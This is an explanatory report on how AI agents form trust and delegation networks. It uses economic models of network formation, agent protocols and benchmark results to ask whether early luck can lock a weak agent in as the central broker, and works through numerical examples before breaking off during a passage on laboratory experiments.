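# Trust Networks Among AI Agents: Can Early Luck Make a Weak Agent the Central Broker?

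## How AI agents choose one another, and what lock-in would mean

A trust network among AI agents is the set of standing relations in which one agent consults, hires or sends work to another. Agents increasingly form these relations themselves, often based on a short record of past dealings. In some economic models of network formation, including one by Yangbo Song and Mihaela van der Schaar, members learn a partner's worth only by working with it. Chance can then put a weak member at the centre of the network and keep it there. Whether the same can happen among AI agents depends on how they find partners and what they know when they choose. It also takes some care to tell whether luck produced the result.

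### How one agent comes to depend on another

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, reasons about a problem and acts over several steps without a person directing each one. LaMontagne's definition in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* specifies that it runs on a large language model (LLM). The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a request that the surrounding software carries out. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual examples: searching the web, opening a file, querying a database or running a script.

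An agent's tool call may go to an ordinary program, such as a weather service, or to another agent. The calling agent can consult the other agent, asking for information or a second opinion while keeping the task, or delegate part of the task to it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that delegation passes on authority and responsibility as well as work, so the delegating agent takes a risk and needs some reason to trust the other agent. Delegation is often hierarchical, with an agent called an orchestrator splitting up a job and assigning the pieces to sub-agents, but it can also occur between equals.

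When the agents have different owners, one may buy from the other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that offers to pay a second robot for a job nearby. Before accepting, the second robot pays a third agent with a wider view of the area to check whether the price is fair. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that a payment protocol such as x402 lets an agent pay, but the other side still has to decide whether to deal with it. Stewart Gloster and colleagues see only the early foundations of this kind of trade in place.

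Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero describe four options for an agent with a task. It can do the work alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent it has come to trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. Early luck matters most in the choice between the trusted agent and the new one, because an agent that always returns to the trusted partner learns nothing about the others. Developers used to choose an agent's partners in advance by building fixed teams. According to *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agent marketplaces and orchestration software are beginning to leave that choice to the coordinating agent.

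### What the protocols leave open

Two technical standards carry much of this traffic. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills and the ways to reach it. A client agent reads the card, sends a task and tracks it until it ends, without seeing the other agent's model, memory or plan.

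The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to find another agent's card. A client can fetch it from a standard location on that agent's web domain or search a registry that collects cards. A developer can also enter the partner in the client's settings beforehand, which leaves the client no choice.

Both protocols define how the parties communicate but leave the applications that use them to decide whom to trust, as Xiong, Li and colleagues point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The skills on an Agent Card are the agent's own description of itself, and Ghumare compares the examples listed there to product copy. In MCP, similarly, a supplier can attach labels describing how its tool behaves, but a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that clients must treat these labels as untrusted by default and decide for themselves how much weight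 to give them.

A registry could fill the gap, but not every registry does. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined the agent registry that Amazon's cloud business runs for companies. They found search, access control and audit logs, but no trust score and no record of how agents had behaved. ERC-8004, a set of public registries on Ethereum and other blockchains, does collect feedback on agents.

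### The evidence behind a choice

An agent that looks beyond how other agents describe themselves can use three kinds of evidence. The most direct is its own experience with them, but this is also the slowest to collect because each new observation requires a task that may go wrong. After three jobs with a partner, an agent still knows little about the partner's true quality, a condition economists call incomplete information.

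A reputation score pools the experience of many agents into a rating that others can read. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero distinguish reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that each delegating agent sets for the task at hand. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous job. An agent can also game its score, for instance by accepting only easy work.

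The third kind of evidence is the record a router can keep of how often each agent succeeds at each kind of work. A router is an agent or program that decides which agent receives a task. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled such records by running eleven language models on practice tasks. They measured each model's pass rate on each of seven skills and wrote the results on a card for each model. The models then worked on new tasks and could delegate parts of them to one another.

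According to its card, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed nine of eleven tasks that required following a company's policies, ranking second on that skill. But this is a short record. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of only 60 per cent would still pass nine or more of them about 12 per cent of the time.

Agents do not always use good statistics when they have access to them. When the models in *DecisionBench* saw only one another's names, they picked the model with the best record on the relevant skill in 14.2 per cent of delegations. When they could look up the cards, the share rose to only 29.5 per cent.

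How far a lucky result spreads depends on the kind of evidence. A fluke in an agent's own dealings misleads only that agent. A fluke in a shared score reaches everyone who reads the score. A fluke in a router's statistics can redirect the work of agents that made no choice themselves.

### A network of five agents

Suppose there are five agents, A to E, each with a different owner. A link is a standing relation between two of them, and a network is the whole pattern of links. Five agents can form at most ten links. If B, C, D and E each have a link to A and none to one another, the network has four links and forms a star with A at the centre.

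A is a hub because it has far more links than any other agent. If it only translates documents for the other four, it is just a popular supplier. It is also a broker if it passes C's requests to D or decides which agent gets which task. C then benefits from D without having a link to D, and would lose this indirect benefit if it dropped A.

Suppose A handles 60 per cent of its tasks correctly and B handles 90 per cent. A star around B would need the same four links and would serve everyone better, but at the start nobody knows this. If C tries each of them once, there is a 6 per cent chance that A succeeds and B fails, and C may then settle on A. The others may follow C, or may get the same results when they try A and B themselves.

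### Three tests for lock-in

A weak agent may be at the centre of a star network for reasons other than luck, so the claim that early luck locked it in as the broker has to pass three tests.

One is a rerun test, which starts the same five agents again with the same abilities but lets the early successes and failures fall differently. If luck decides who becomes the broker, A will end up at the centre in some reruns and B or D in others. This dependence on the order and luck of early events is called path dependence. Researchers can rerun a simulation as often as they like, but a real marketplace runs only once, so evidence from deployed systems can seldom meet this test directly.

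There must also have been a better agent available. If all five agents are equally good, luck may well determine which one becomes the hub, but nobody is worse off. The fair comparison is between a star around A and a star around B, judged from the start, before any links exist. Once a star has formed around A, A is useful to C simply because it connects C to everyone else, and B, with its single link, looks like a poor substitute.

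The last test is persistence. Agents that learn from experience normally make early mistakes, and a mistake that is soon corrected is not lock-in. To count as lock-in, an agent's central position must last longer than it would take for evidence to correct the mistake. In the example, A has the better record in 6 per cent of cases after one task each, and in about 0.6 per cent after twenty tasks each. Forty tasks, divided evenly, would therefore nearly always have been enough to reveal the difference. If A is still central after several thousand tasks, the network has locked in, even if B never received its twenty tasks, which may be why A is still central.

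Concentration alone is not enough to pass the rerun test. Suppose B, the best of the five agents, gathers all the links in every rerun. The star around B is as concentrated as the star around A, but B is always at the centre and no better agent was passed over. An orchestrator that a developer has placed above four sub-agents also fails the test, however weak it is, because the design makes it central in every rerun.

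Systematic bias is harder to tell from luck, since it can also put a mediocre agent in the middle. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied it with tools in place of agents. They let seven language models choose among five interchangeable online services, and did this for ten kinds of service with a hundred requests each. For every request they rotated the list so that each service came first once. A model without bias would choose each service a fifth of the time. The researchers measured the distance from that even split as

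½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|,

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to service i. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the average distance was 0.37, which means that 37 per cent of its choices would have had to go to other services to make the split even. The figure hardly moved across three separate runs, and five of the seven models tended to share the same favourites. A preference this stable fails the rerun test. It fails the better-agent test as well, because the services were interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found a comparable bias in delegation between models, which favoured models from their own vendor at 1.5 to 3.7 times the rate that chance would predict.

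Giving neglected agents more trials can correct the effects of bad luck, but a biased chooser may still pass over the better agent no matter how long its record grows.

Bias and luck can also combine. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents bought meals and building work from agents representing businesses. Every model they tested favoured the first offer it received, and first offers won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. This bias is systematic, but which business answers first may be a matter of luck, so luck can decide the sale. The experiment could not show lock-in because the agents learned nothing from one purchase to the next, so an early win could not influence later purchases.

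Three mechanisms could give an early win that kind of lasting effect. Other agents may identify the hub as weak but keep their links to it because it connects them to others. They may never try a better agent, so no record of its quality exists. Or agents that already have many links may attract new ones faster than the rest.

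## How a weak agent can become a permanent hub by chance

Agents may stay linked to a weak hub because of its connections, even after they learn how weak it is. Researchers can use economic models of network formation to work out when this happens and how much it harms the group.

### What a link is worth

These models go back to *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996). In its connections model, each agent gains from everyone it can reach through the network, though less from those further away, and its only losses come from maintaining its own direct links. All the agents are alike, so the others do equally well whichever one is the hub.

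Song and van der Schaar (2015), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, let the agents differ in how much they bring their partners. They had already done so in an earlier model with short-sighted agents, and it is in this earlier model that chance can put a weak agent at the centre. The payoff of agent i in one period is

uᵢ = Σⱼ δ^(dᵢⱼ − 1) f(θⱼ) − c nᵢ.

The sum runs over all agents j that i can reach. Agent j has type θⱼ, and f(θⱼ) is the benefit an agent of that type brings a direct partner. The distance dᵢⱼ is the number of links in the shortest path between i and j. The discount δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the benefit that remains after each additional link. Agent i has nᵢ links and loses c per link in every period.

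A direct partner is one link away, so the exponent on δ is zero and the agent receives the full benefit. Jackson and Wolinsky's formula, reproduced in *Segregation in Social Networks of Heterogeneous Agents Acting under Incomplete Information* (Zhang and Carver, 2022), discounts even direct benefits once. The difference matters in Song and van der Schaar's simulation of their earlier model, where a high-type agent brought a direct partner 6, a low-type agent brought 4, a link cost 5, and δ was 0.6. If direct benefits were discounted too, the best possible first link would bring 3.6 at a cost of 5, and no network would form.

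An agent's type does not directly affect its own payoff. A low type reduces the payoffs only of the agents that link to it, and a low-type agent gains as much from a good partner as any other agent would.

### Strangers who learn by linking

Links form one at a time, in a process that Song and van der Schaar took from *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (Watts, 2001). In each period, two agents are chosen at random, with every pair equally likely. If they are not linked, they form a link when both agree. If they are already linked, either can end the link without the other's consent.

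A short-sighted agent compares its payoff with the link to its payoff without it, as the network stands, and gives no thought to what the others will do next. The agents also start without knowing one another's types. They share a belief about how likely a stranger is to be a high type, and they find out the truth about a partner by linking to it. There is no noise in what they learn, so one link settles the matter. If p is the chance they give a stranger of being a high type, the stranger is worth

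6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p

in expectation. This covers the cost of 5 if p is at least one half, assuming that agents who expect to break even agree to link.

When all agents know one another's types from the start (complete information), the networks that form and last typically contain only agents of relatively high value. With incomplete information, Song and van der Schaar found a much wider range of lasting networks. Two networks with the same shape may have different agents at the center, and an agent can get there by chance alone. All of this can happen even if the agents eventually learn everything about one another.

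Zhang and Carver restate a theorem that gives part of this result. It concerns pairwise stable networks, in which no agent would gain by cutting a link and no two agents would both gain by adding one. If agents are optimistic enough to link to any stranger they meet, every network that can form with complete information can also form without it, and the same holds for every stable network. Zhang and Carver (2021) proved in an earlier version of their work, *The Impact of Incomplete Information on Network Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, that the reverse is false. Some links form and survive that would not have lasted if the agents had known whom they were linking to.

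Their model supports only part of the argument about weak hubs, however. A link has a low cost between two agents of the same hidden type and a high cost otherwise, so an agent can be a bad match for some partners, but no agent is a weak partner for everyone. Zhang and Carver also focused more on prejudice, which is a systematic bias, than on luck. Their agents guess a stranger's type from its visible group membership, and even mildly biased guesses separated the groups in their simulations.

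The network forms only if agents are optimistic enough about strangers. With Song and van der Schaar's example values, if agents thought that only 40 per cent of strangers were high types, a stranger would be worth 4.8, so nobody would form the first link. Even agents that were ideal partners for one another would remain alone.

Song and van der Schaar simulated the process for 2,500 periods, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, so each pair would meet about 55 times in a run, which leaves many chances to correct a bad link. To count the different networks, Song and van der Schaar treated the network at the end of each run as stable and ignored differences that came only from swapping agents of the same type.

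Another set of simulations used three types of agent, worth 15, 10 or 4 to a direct partner, in varying proportions. In the least favourable mix, four in seven agents were of the lowest type, but a stranger was still worth about 7.3 on average, well above the link cost of 5. A few very good agents can therefore make everyone willing to link to a stranger, even though some strangers will be weak.

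### Ten agents, one of them weak

The following small example, constructed for this report, uses Song and van der Schaar's formula and their two-type values. Suppose there are nine high-type agents, H1 to H9, and one low-type agent, L.

With complete information, L never gains a link. The first agent to link to L would get 4 and give up 5, a net loss of 1. This stays true after the high types have linked to each other, because L still can't connect a new partner to anyone else.

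Now suppose that the agents do not know one another's types but believe, correctly, that nine in ten are high. A stranger then has an expected value of 5.8. If L and H1 happen to be picked first, they link, and H1 learns that the link was a mistake, because its payoff is 4 − 5 = −1.

Next, chance picks L and H2. If H2 knows nothing about L, it agrees for the same reason as H1. But it would also agree if it knew exactly what L was, because L now comes with a connection to H1:

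4 + 0.6 × 6 − 5 = 2.6.

From then on, H1 also earns 2.6 and no longer wants to leave. Only the first link depended on not knowing L's type. Every later arrival could know it and still join, because L offers access to more agents each time.

If L meets all the others before they link to one another, the result is a star with L at the centre and nine agents around it as spokes. Each spoke receives 4 from L and 3.6 from each of the eight other spokes, and it pays for one link:

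4 + 8 × 3.6 − 5 = 27.8.

No agent has a reason to add or cut a link. A spoke that cut its link would fall from 27.8 to zero. Two spokes that linked directly would each receive 6 from the other instead of 3.6, but the gain of 2.4 is less than the link's cost of 5. L keeps all its links because each one brings it 6 and costs 5. The star therefore survives even though every spoke learned L's type when it first linked.

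Indirect benefits protect L. In *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics* (2015), agents receive no such benefits, and links form and break as agents revise their beliefs about their partners.

L could not stay at the edge of this network. If L's only link were to H1, H1 would gain 4 from a link that costs it 5, and would cut it at the next opportunity. With these values, a low type keeps its partners only if it connects them to other agents, so it ends up either as a broker or with no links.

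L can also reach the centre when the agents know one another's types. If a link cost 3 instead of 5, the others would knowingly link to L, and a direct link between two spokes would still not be worth its cost. A star around L could then form and last purely because of the order in which the agents met. If a link cost less than 2.4, the spokes would link directly to one another and no star would survive. The star around L depends on ignorance when a link costs more than a low type is worth by itself but no more than a stranger is worth on average. With nine high types in ten, that cost is between 4 and 5.8.

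### Whether the first partner stays

The critical moment comes right after the first link, when H1 knows it has made a mistake and nobody else has joined. The outcome then depends on how soon H1 can leave.

Suppose first that two linked agents review their link only when they are randomly paired again. Nine of the 45 possible pairs include L. One is with H1, which would end the link, and the other eight are with new agents, so L has an 89 per cent chance of meeting a new agent before it meets H1 again. Occasionally this will not help, because the new agent has already linked to H1 and can reach L through H1.

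If an agent can review all its links whenever it is picked at random, H1 has more opportunities to leave. Nine pairs include H1, while eight pair L with a new agent, so L's chance of finding a second partner before H1 leaves falls to 8 in 17, or 47 per cent.

Song and van der Schaar's model with foresighted agents allows every agent to cut any of its links in every period. If short-sighted agents had the same freedom, H1 would leave in the period after it learned L's type, before L had a second partner to offer. Every agent that linked to L afterwards would do the same, and L would never become a hub.

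This kind of weak hub therefore requires a delay between when agents find out that a partner is weak and when they leave it. For AI agents, a month-long contract or an orchestrator that reviews its partners once a week would create that delay. An agent that can drop a partner after a single bad call would be much harder to trap.

### How often luck produces a star

L needs much more luck to complete a star than to gain a second spoke. If L has k spokes in a group of N agents, all willing to link to strangers, the chance that the next new link is also L's is 2/(N + k). L completes the star only if every new link is L's. The chance that a particular low type manages this is a little under 1 per cent in a group of five agents and about 1 in 35 million in a group of ten.

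L could also become a broker in a less regular network, for instance by connecting two separate groups, but its position would be less safe. Suppose that H1 has links to H2 and H3, that H5 has links to H6 and H7, and that L connects H1 to H5. If H1 and H5 meet, a direct link would bring H1 an extra 2.4 from H5 and 1.44 from each of H5's two partners. The total gain of 5.28 exceeds the link's cost of 5, and H5 gains just as much. Once linked, they no longer need L and will both drop it. In the full star, a spoke has no partners of its own to offer, so the spokes don't link directly to bypass L.

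Song and van der Schaar describe a similar effect of size. When agents are short-sighted, the early draws determine whether the most efficient network forms and lasts, and such a network becomes less likely as the number of agents grows.

Experiments with people give another reason to doubt that weak agents often end up in the middle. Goeree, Riedl and Ule (*In search of stars*, 2009) had participants form networks in a laboratory, in some treatments without knowing who was valuable. The predicted stars, networks with one participant at the centre, did not appear when all participants were equal, but were frequent when some were worth more to others or could form links more cheaply. One of these advantaged participants was often at the centre. The stars developed gradually, and in groups with a high-value participant the networks became more centralised, stable and efficient as the experiment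 went on.

This suggests that people partly undo the effects of chance in the early rounds. The experiment was not a direct test of Song and van der Schaar's model, though, because participants could form a link without the other person's consent. Valuable participants could not turn anyone away, which makes it easier for them to become the hub.

### What the wrong centre costs

Comparing the star around L with a star of the same ten agents around H1 shows what the group loses by having L in the middle. In the star around H1, a high-type spoke would receive 6 from H1, 3.6 from each of the seven other high-type spokes and 2.4 from L. After subtracting the cost of its link, it would earn 28.6, only 0.8 more than in the star around L. The difference stays at 0.8 however many agents there are, because changing the hub moves one high type a step closer to the spoke and L a step further away, and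 leaves everyone else at the same distance.

But the star around H1 would not last in this form. The link to L gives H1 a benefit of 4 and costs it 5, so H1 would cut the link and leave L outside the network. The remaining spokes would then earn 26.2 each, less than they earn with L at the centre.

| Network | Hub's payoff | Each high-type spoke's payoff | L's payoff | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
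| Star around L | 9 | 27.8 | 9 (L is the hub) | 259.2 |
| Star around H1, L at the edge | 7 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 265.6 |
| Star around H1, L left out | 8 | 26.2 | 0 | 217.6 |

Song and van der Schaar prove that, for values like these, the network with the highest total is a star that includes every agent and has a high type at its centre. Short-sighted agents cannot keep it, because H1 would bear the cost of the link to L while most of the benefit went to others. Each of the eight high-type spokes would gain 2.4 from L's presence at no cost.

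Such conflicts are common in network formation. Jackson and Wolinsky had already shown that a network that is both stable and efficient does not always exist. *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) reviews how individual incentives to form and cut links can conflict with the welfare of the group.

In the example, the conflict is severe enough that not knowing L's type can lead to a more valuable network. If everyone knew L's type from the start, short-sighted agents would leave L out, and the best network they could form would be worth 217.6. The accidental star around L is worth 259.2, about 19 per cent more.

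This makes L a rather harmless case of lock-in. L got its position by luck and keeps it, but a better agent in the same place would raise a spoke's payoff by only 3 per cent. The high types would not want to leave L even as a group, because without L none of them could earn more than 26.2.

L does so little damage because the model separates an agent's own value, measured by the function f, from its quality as a relay. The discount δ measures how much of a benefit gets through an intermediary, and it is the same for every intermediary. So although L is a poor partner, it passes on the other agents' benefits as well as H1 would.

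An AI broker that often misunderstands its own tasks may also garble the requests it forwards or send them to the wrong specialist. In the model, L's lack of ability reduces what a spoke gets by at most 2. If L also relayed badly, the spoke would get less from all eight of the others.

### A hub that also relays badly

Song and van der Schaar did not examine this case, but their formula is easy to extend to it. Let δ now describe only how much L passes on, while every other agent would still pass on 0.6 of a benefit. In a star around L, each spoke then earns

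4 + 8 × 6δ − 5 = 48δ − 1.

Two spokes that link directly each gain 6(1 − δ), the part of the other's value that L was losing. They bypass L only if this exceeds the cost of the link:

6(1 − δ) > 5, or δ < 1/6.

L can therefore lose more than four fifths of what passes through it before any two spokes would gain by bypassing it.

| Share that L passes on (δ) | Each spoke's payoff | Gain from a direct link, which costs 5 | Do two spokes bypass L? |
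|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.2 | 0.6 | No |
| 0.6 | 27.8 | 2.4 | No |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 4.8 | No |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 5.4 | Yes |

Suppose L passes on only a fifth. The spokes earn 8.6 each, although most of them could earn 26.2 in a star around H1. They all know this but cannot form that star one link at a time. If H1 and H2 link directly, each gains 4.8 but pays 5. H3 might then want to link to H1, which would connect it to H2 more reliably than L does. But H1 would again gain only 4.8 for its 5, so it would refuse.

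H1 has no reason to take over as the hub either. It would earn 8 with links to the eight other high types and none to L, slightly less than the 8.6 it earns as a spoke. The eight others would each gain 17.6 from the change and could easily compensate H1 for its loss of 0.6, but the model has no payments between agents, and a hub earns nothing extra for passing things on. In a market where brokers can charge fees, a better relay would have more reason to compete for L's position. L could also use its fees to keep that position, for instance by undercutting the newcomer.

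Even without payments, the nine high types could all do better if they changed their links together. H1 and H2 could link to each other and share the work, with four of the other high types linked to H1 and three to H2. H1 would earn 15.8, H2 18.4 and each of the others more than 20. Song and van der Schaar call a network core-stable if no group of agents could do better by leaving to form its own network. The star around L is core-stable when L relays as well as everyone else, but not when L passes on only a fifth. In that case, the star survives only because the agents change their links one pair at a time.

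The spokes' value also affects how long a bad relay can last. In the simulations with three types of agent, a direct link to one of the best agents was worth 15. Even if the hub passed on 0.6 of that value, two of the best agents would each gain 6 by linking directly, more than the 5 a link requires, so they would stop relying on the hub to reach each other. A weak hub is safest among partners of middling value, who are worth reaching through the hub but not worth a second link.

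More information would not help the spokes leave a bad relay, because they already know how weak L is. They would need a way to leave together or links that use fewer resources.

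## What changes when agents keep learning, plan ahead or differ slightly

The weak agent L's position as hub depends on strong assumptions. Its partners learn its quality from a single link, think only about the current period and start with the same beliefs about strangers, and L charges them nothing for connecting them. Changing these assumptions one at a time helps show which ones keep L in place. As in the ten-agent example, L is worth 4 to a direct partner and every other agent is worth 6, a link costs 5, and an intermediary passes on 0.6 of a benefit.

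### Learning from noisy results

In *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics*, Simpson Zhang and Mihaela van der Schaar model agents that keep learning about each other from noisy evidence instead of learning once. Each agent has a fixed quality q. At first the others know only that q comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each period, a partner receives q on average, with random fluctuations, minus c for the link. An agent's reputation is its partners' estimate of q, which they update as they all see everything it delivers to any of them.

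Partners keep their links to an agent while its reputation stays above c and cut them when it falls to c. They have the same evidence and the same costs, so they all do so at the same time. An agent without links delivers nothing, so it can never repair its reputation and its exclusion is permanent.

An agent whose true quality is c or lower always ends up excluded, because the evidence eventually exposes it. A better agent stays only if no unlucky run ever takes its reputation down to c. The chance that its partners drop it is

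exp(−2(μ − c)(q − c)/σ²).

The table applies this formula to a link cost of 5 and a variance of 1.

| Starting reputation (μ) | Chance of losing an agent of quality 5.5 | Quality 6 | Quality 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5.8 | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 6.5 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Good agents are most likely to be dropped when strangers seem barely worth a link, because a few bad results are then enough to end the relationship. Most of the risk comes early, while each new result still changes the estimate of an agent's quality a lot. If two agents of quality 5.5 and 7 both start with an estimate of 5.2, there is an 8 per cent chance that the others keep the weaker one and permanently drop the better one.

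Faster learning makes an exclusion happen sooner but doesn't make it more likely. An agent with nine links reveals its quality nine times as fast as an agent with one, so a hub's weakness is discovered sooner than any other agent's. L, which is worth less than a link costs, could not stay at the centre in this model.

However, the model leaves out indirect benefits. When they are added back, noise helps L. Suppose H1 starts with an estimate of 5.8 for L, with a standard deviation of 1, and the results of a single period have a standard deviation of 4. H1's initial belief carries as much weight as 16 periods of results. If L delivers its true average of 4, H1 needs 13 periods to bring its estimate below 5. With one random pair meeting per period, L has a 92 per cent chance of meeting another agent in those 13 periods. If that agent links to L, H1 no longer wants to leave. Noisy results can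 therefore let L become a hub even when its partners can drop it at any time, which was not possible when one link revealed everything.

Zhang and van der Schaar consider paying agents a subsidy for each link, so that they tolerate partners with a lower reputation. With a subsidy of 1, the chance of losing an agent of quality 6 that starts with a reputation of 5.2 falls from 67 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But more weak agents also stay. An agent of quality 4.5, which would certainly lose its links without the subsidy, keeps them 70 per cent of the time.

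### Planning ahead

Short-sighted agents could not keep the best network in the example, the star around H1 with L at its edge, because H1 would cut its link to L. Song and van der Schaar prove that patient agents can keep it. For any network that gives every agent a positive payoff, there is an equilibrium in which the network forms and lasts, provided that agents care enough about the future and can learn from a public signal when someone has departed from the plan.

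The threat of a shutdown keeps the network together. Agents form only the links in the planned network. If any agent breaks the plan, all of them cut all their links for a fixed number of periods and then start again. H1 could save 1 by cutting its link to L, but it would then lose its whole payoff of 7 in every period of the shutdown.

The same theorem supports the star around L, which also benefits everyone. Song and van der Schaar call the mechanism a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because agents build whichever network they all expect. The theorem does not determine what they expect. If they expect the early central agent to stay central, luck still decides the outcome, but through expectations instead of the order of meetings. Letting groups break away does not rule out the star around L, because no group would gain by leaving it.

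Patience makes agents more willing to explore. In the version of the theorem with hidden types, the agents first link to everyone until they know all the types. They next form a temporary network that rewards those who will later have no links, and then build the final one. Ignorance of types therefore need not determine who becomes the hub, but a low type may still become the hub because everyone expects it to.

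Some agents that would make good hubs would refuse the position however patient they were. In one of Song and van der Schaar's examples, one high-type agent is worth 3 to a partner, three low types are worth 0.5 each, and each agent loses 2 for every link it has. When intermediaries pass on 0.8 of a benefit, the star around the high type has the largest total payoff, 0.9. But the hub gains 1.5 and loses 6, so it would rather have no links.

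The threat also requires patient agents and a long shutdown. In a three-agent example, it works if agents value a payoff in the next period at more than 97 per cent of the same payoff now and the shutdown lasts at least 60 periods. An AI agent's owner would have little reason to stop all its business for that long because two strangers had broken a link. Song and van der Schaar argue that foresight fits real networks better because Facebook friendships and collaborations among physicists, like the efficient network in their model, are more clustered than the networks short-sighted agents form. But clustering measures how often an agent's partners are linked to each other, not whether the best agent is at the centre.

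### Beliefs that prevent a first meeting

Nothing in these models helps an agent that nobody will try. Zhang and Carver let each agent hold its own belief about whether a stranger shares its hidden type. A direct link brings a benefit of δ and costs c_L if the types match, or the higher amount c_H if they do not. Two agents with no other links will meet only if each believes that the chance of a match is at least

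(c_H − δ)/(c_H − c_L).

One pessimistic agent is enough to prevent a link, even if the two would have matched. In the base case of Zhang and Carver's simulations, δ was 0.7, a link between matching agents cost 0.2 and a mismatch cost 1, so two agents linked only if each put the chance of a match at 37.5 per cent or more. The true chance was about half. An agent with accurate beliefs would therefore have refused a first link if a mismatch had cost more than 1.2. Biased agents still formed links at higher costs because some of them overestimated the chance of a match.

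The required belief is lower for a stranger who already has partners. If the stranger is the hub of a separate group of m agents, an outsider will agree to link when its belief reaches

(c_H − δ − (m − 1)δ²)/(c_H − c_L).

Suppose a mismatch carries a penalty of 2. Linking to a stranger with no partners is then worthwhile only if the outsider puts the chance of a match at 72 per cent or more. This threshold falls to 45 per cent if the stranger has one partner and 18 per cent if it has two. With three partners, the stranger is worth a link even if the outsider is certain of a mismatch. Pessimism therefore protects an early hub, because agents too doubtful to try an unconnected newcomer will still join the hub. A better newcomer may never get a trial.

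Such doubts are a systematic bias if they apply to everyone with a certain label. Luck plays a part if the doubts come from a few early dealings that happened to go badly.

### Brokers that take a share

L earned nothing for connecting its partners. *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) models a network in which brokers earn a share of the surplus they make possible. Any two agents with a path between them create a surplus of 1. If they have a direct link, each gets half. Otherwise they split the surplus equally with every intermediary that lies on all paths between them, so in a star, two spokes and the hub get a third each.

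With ten agents and a link cost of 0.4, the hub of a star earns 12.9 and each spoke about 2.8. Two spokes that linked directly would each raise their share from a third to a half, too little to justify the link's cost. Other networks tend to turn into a star. In a long chain, an agent at the end and one in the middle both gain by linking, since the first gets a shorter path and the second gets more business. In a ring, two agents on opposite sides can link to each other, drop one link each and become the middle of a chain. Goyal and Vega-Redondo prove that in large groups, for link costs between 1/6 and 1/2, the star is the only network that survives when pairs of agents can change their links together. At somewhat higher costs, a network with no links can survive too.

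All the agents in this model are identical, so only chance determines which one becomes the hub. The outcome is path-dependent but not locked in, and identical agents earn very different incomes.

The broker's income also gives others a reason to challenge it. Suppose spoke S replaced its link to the hub with a link to another spoke, R. R would then stand between S and everyone else and gain 1.85. S would lose 0.58, because it would reach most of the others through two intermediaries instead of one. The model fixes everyone's share, so R cannot compensate S, and S refuses. If agents could pay one another, R could easily cover S's loss. The hub would lose only 0.68 by letting S go, so it would not outbid R for this first customer. R could do this without being a better relay than the hub, and a better relay could offer more. A weak broker is therefore safer where its rivals cannot pay its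 customers to switch.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo also consider limiting how many links each agent can have. They expect several hubs to emerge, linked to one another and each with its own spokes. A weak hub would then control only part of the network.

### Small differences that decide the hub

The strongest theoretical case against luck comes from Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*. They set out to explain why most people get their information from a few others who hardly differ from them. Each player decides how much information to gather, at a cost of c per unit, and whom to link to, at a cost of k per link. A link gives both players access to what the other has gathered. Player i's payoff is

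f(xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ) − c xᵢ − k nᵢ,

where xᵢ is the amount i gathers, the sum covers the players i is linked to, and nᵢ is the number of links i pays for. Each extra unit of information is worth less than the one before, so players stop gathering when the next unit would be worth less than it costs.

When all players are identical, any of them can be the hub that gathers information for the rest. But if one player can gather information slightly more easily, that player is the sole hub in the only equilibrium.

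A numerical example shows how a small advantage can have such a large effect. Let f(y) = 2 ln(1 + y) and c = 1, so that an ordinary player wants exactly 1 unit of information. A player whose cost is 5 per cent lower wants about 1.105. Suppose an ordinary player is the hub and gathers 1 unit, while the low-cost player is a spoke and gathers the other 0.105 it wants. Information flows both ways along the link, so the hub now has more than it wants and gathers 0.105 less. The low-cost player makes up the difference, and the hub cuts back again. This continues until linking to the old hub is no longer worthwhile and the low-cost player supplies everyone.

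Chance has no lasting effect here, because even a slightly better rival displaces the early hub. An observer could still mistake the outcome for luck, since the hub and the other players are almost the same. Only the rerun test would show that it wasn't luck, because the same player would end up at the centre every time. That player need not be the most able, since Galeotti and Goyal find that a slightly greater need for information has the same effect as a lower cost.

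The argument does not apply to L, because L supplies access to other agents, which a rival cannot offer until those agents have moved. Galeotti and Goyal's hub supplies information that it has gathered itself, so a rival can replace it by gathering more. When Galeotti and Goyal let players pass on information from others, a second kind of influential player appears, the connector, who gathers little but links those who gather a lot. Their result for small differences therefore applies more to popular suppliers than to brokers. It also assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs, so no player has to discover who is better.

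### What people did in the laboratory

Goeree, Riedl and Ule tested such predictions on 234 participants in Amsterdam and California, who played in fixed groups of six for 30 rounds. In each round, they all chose their links at the same time and then saw the whole network and their own earnings. Whoever made a link paid for it, but both sides benefited.

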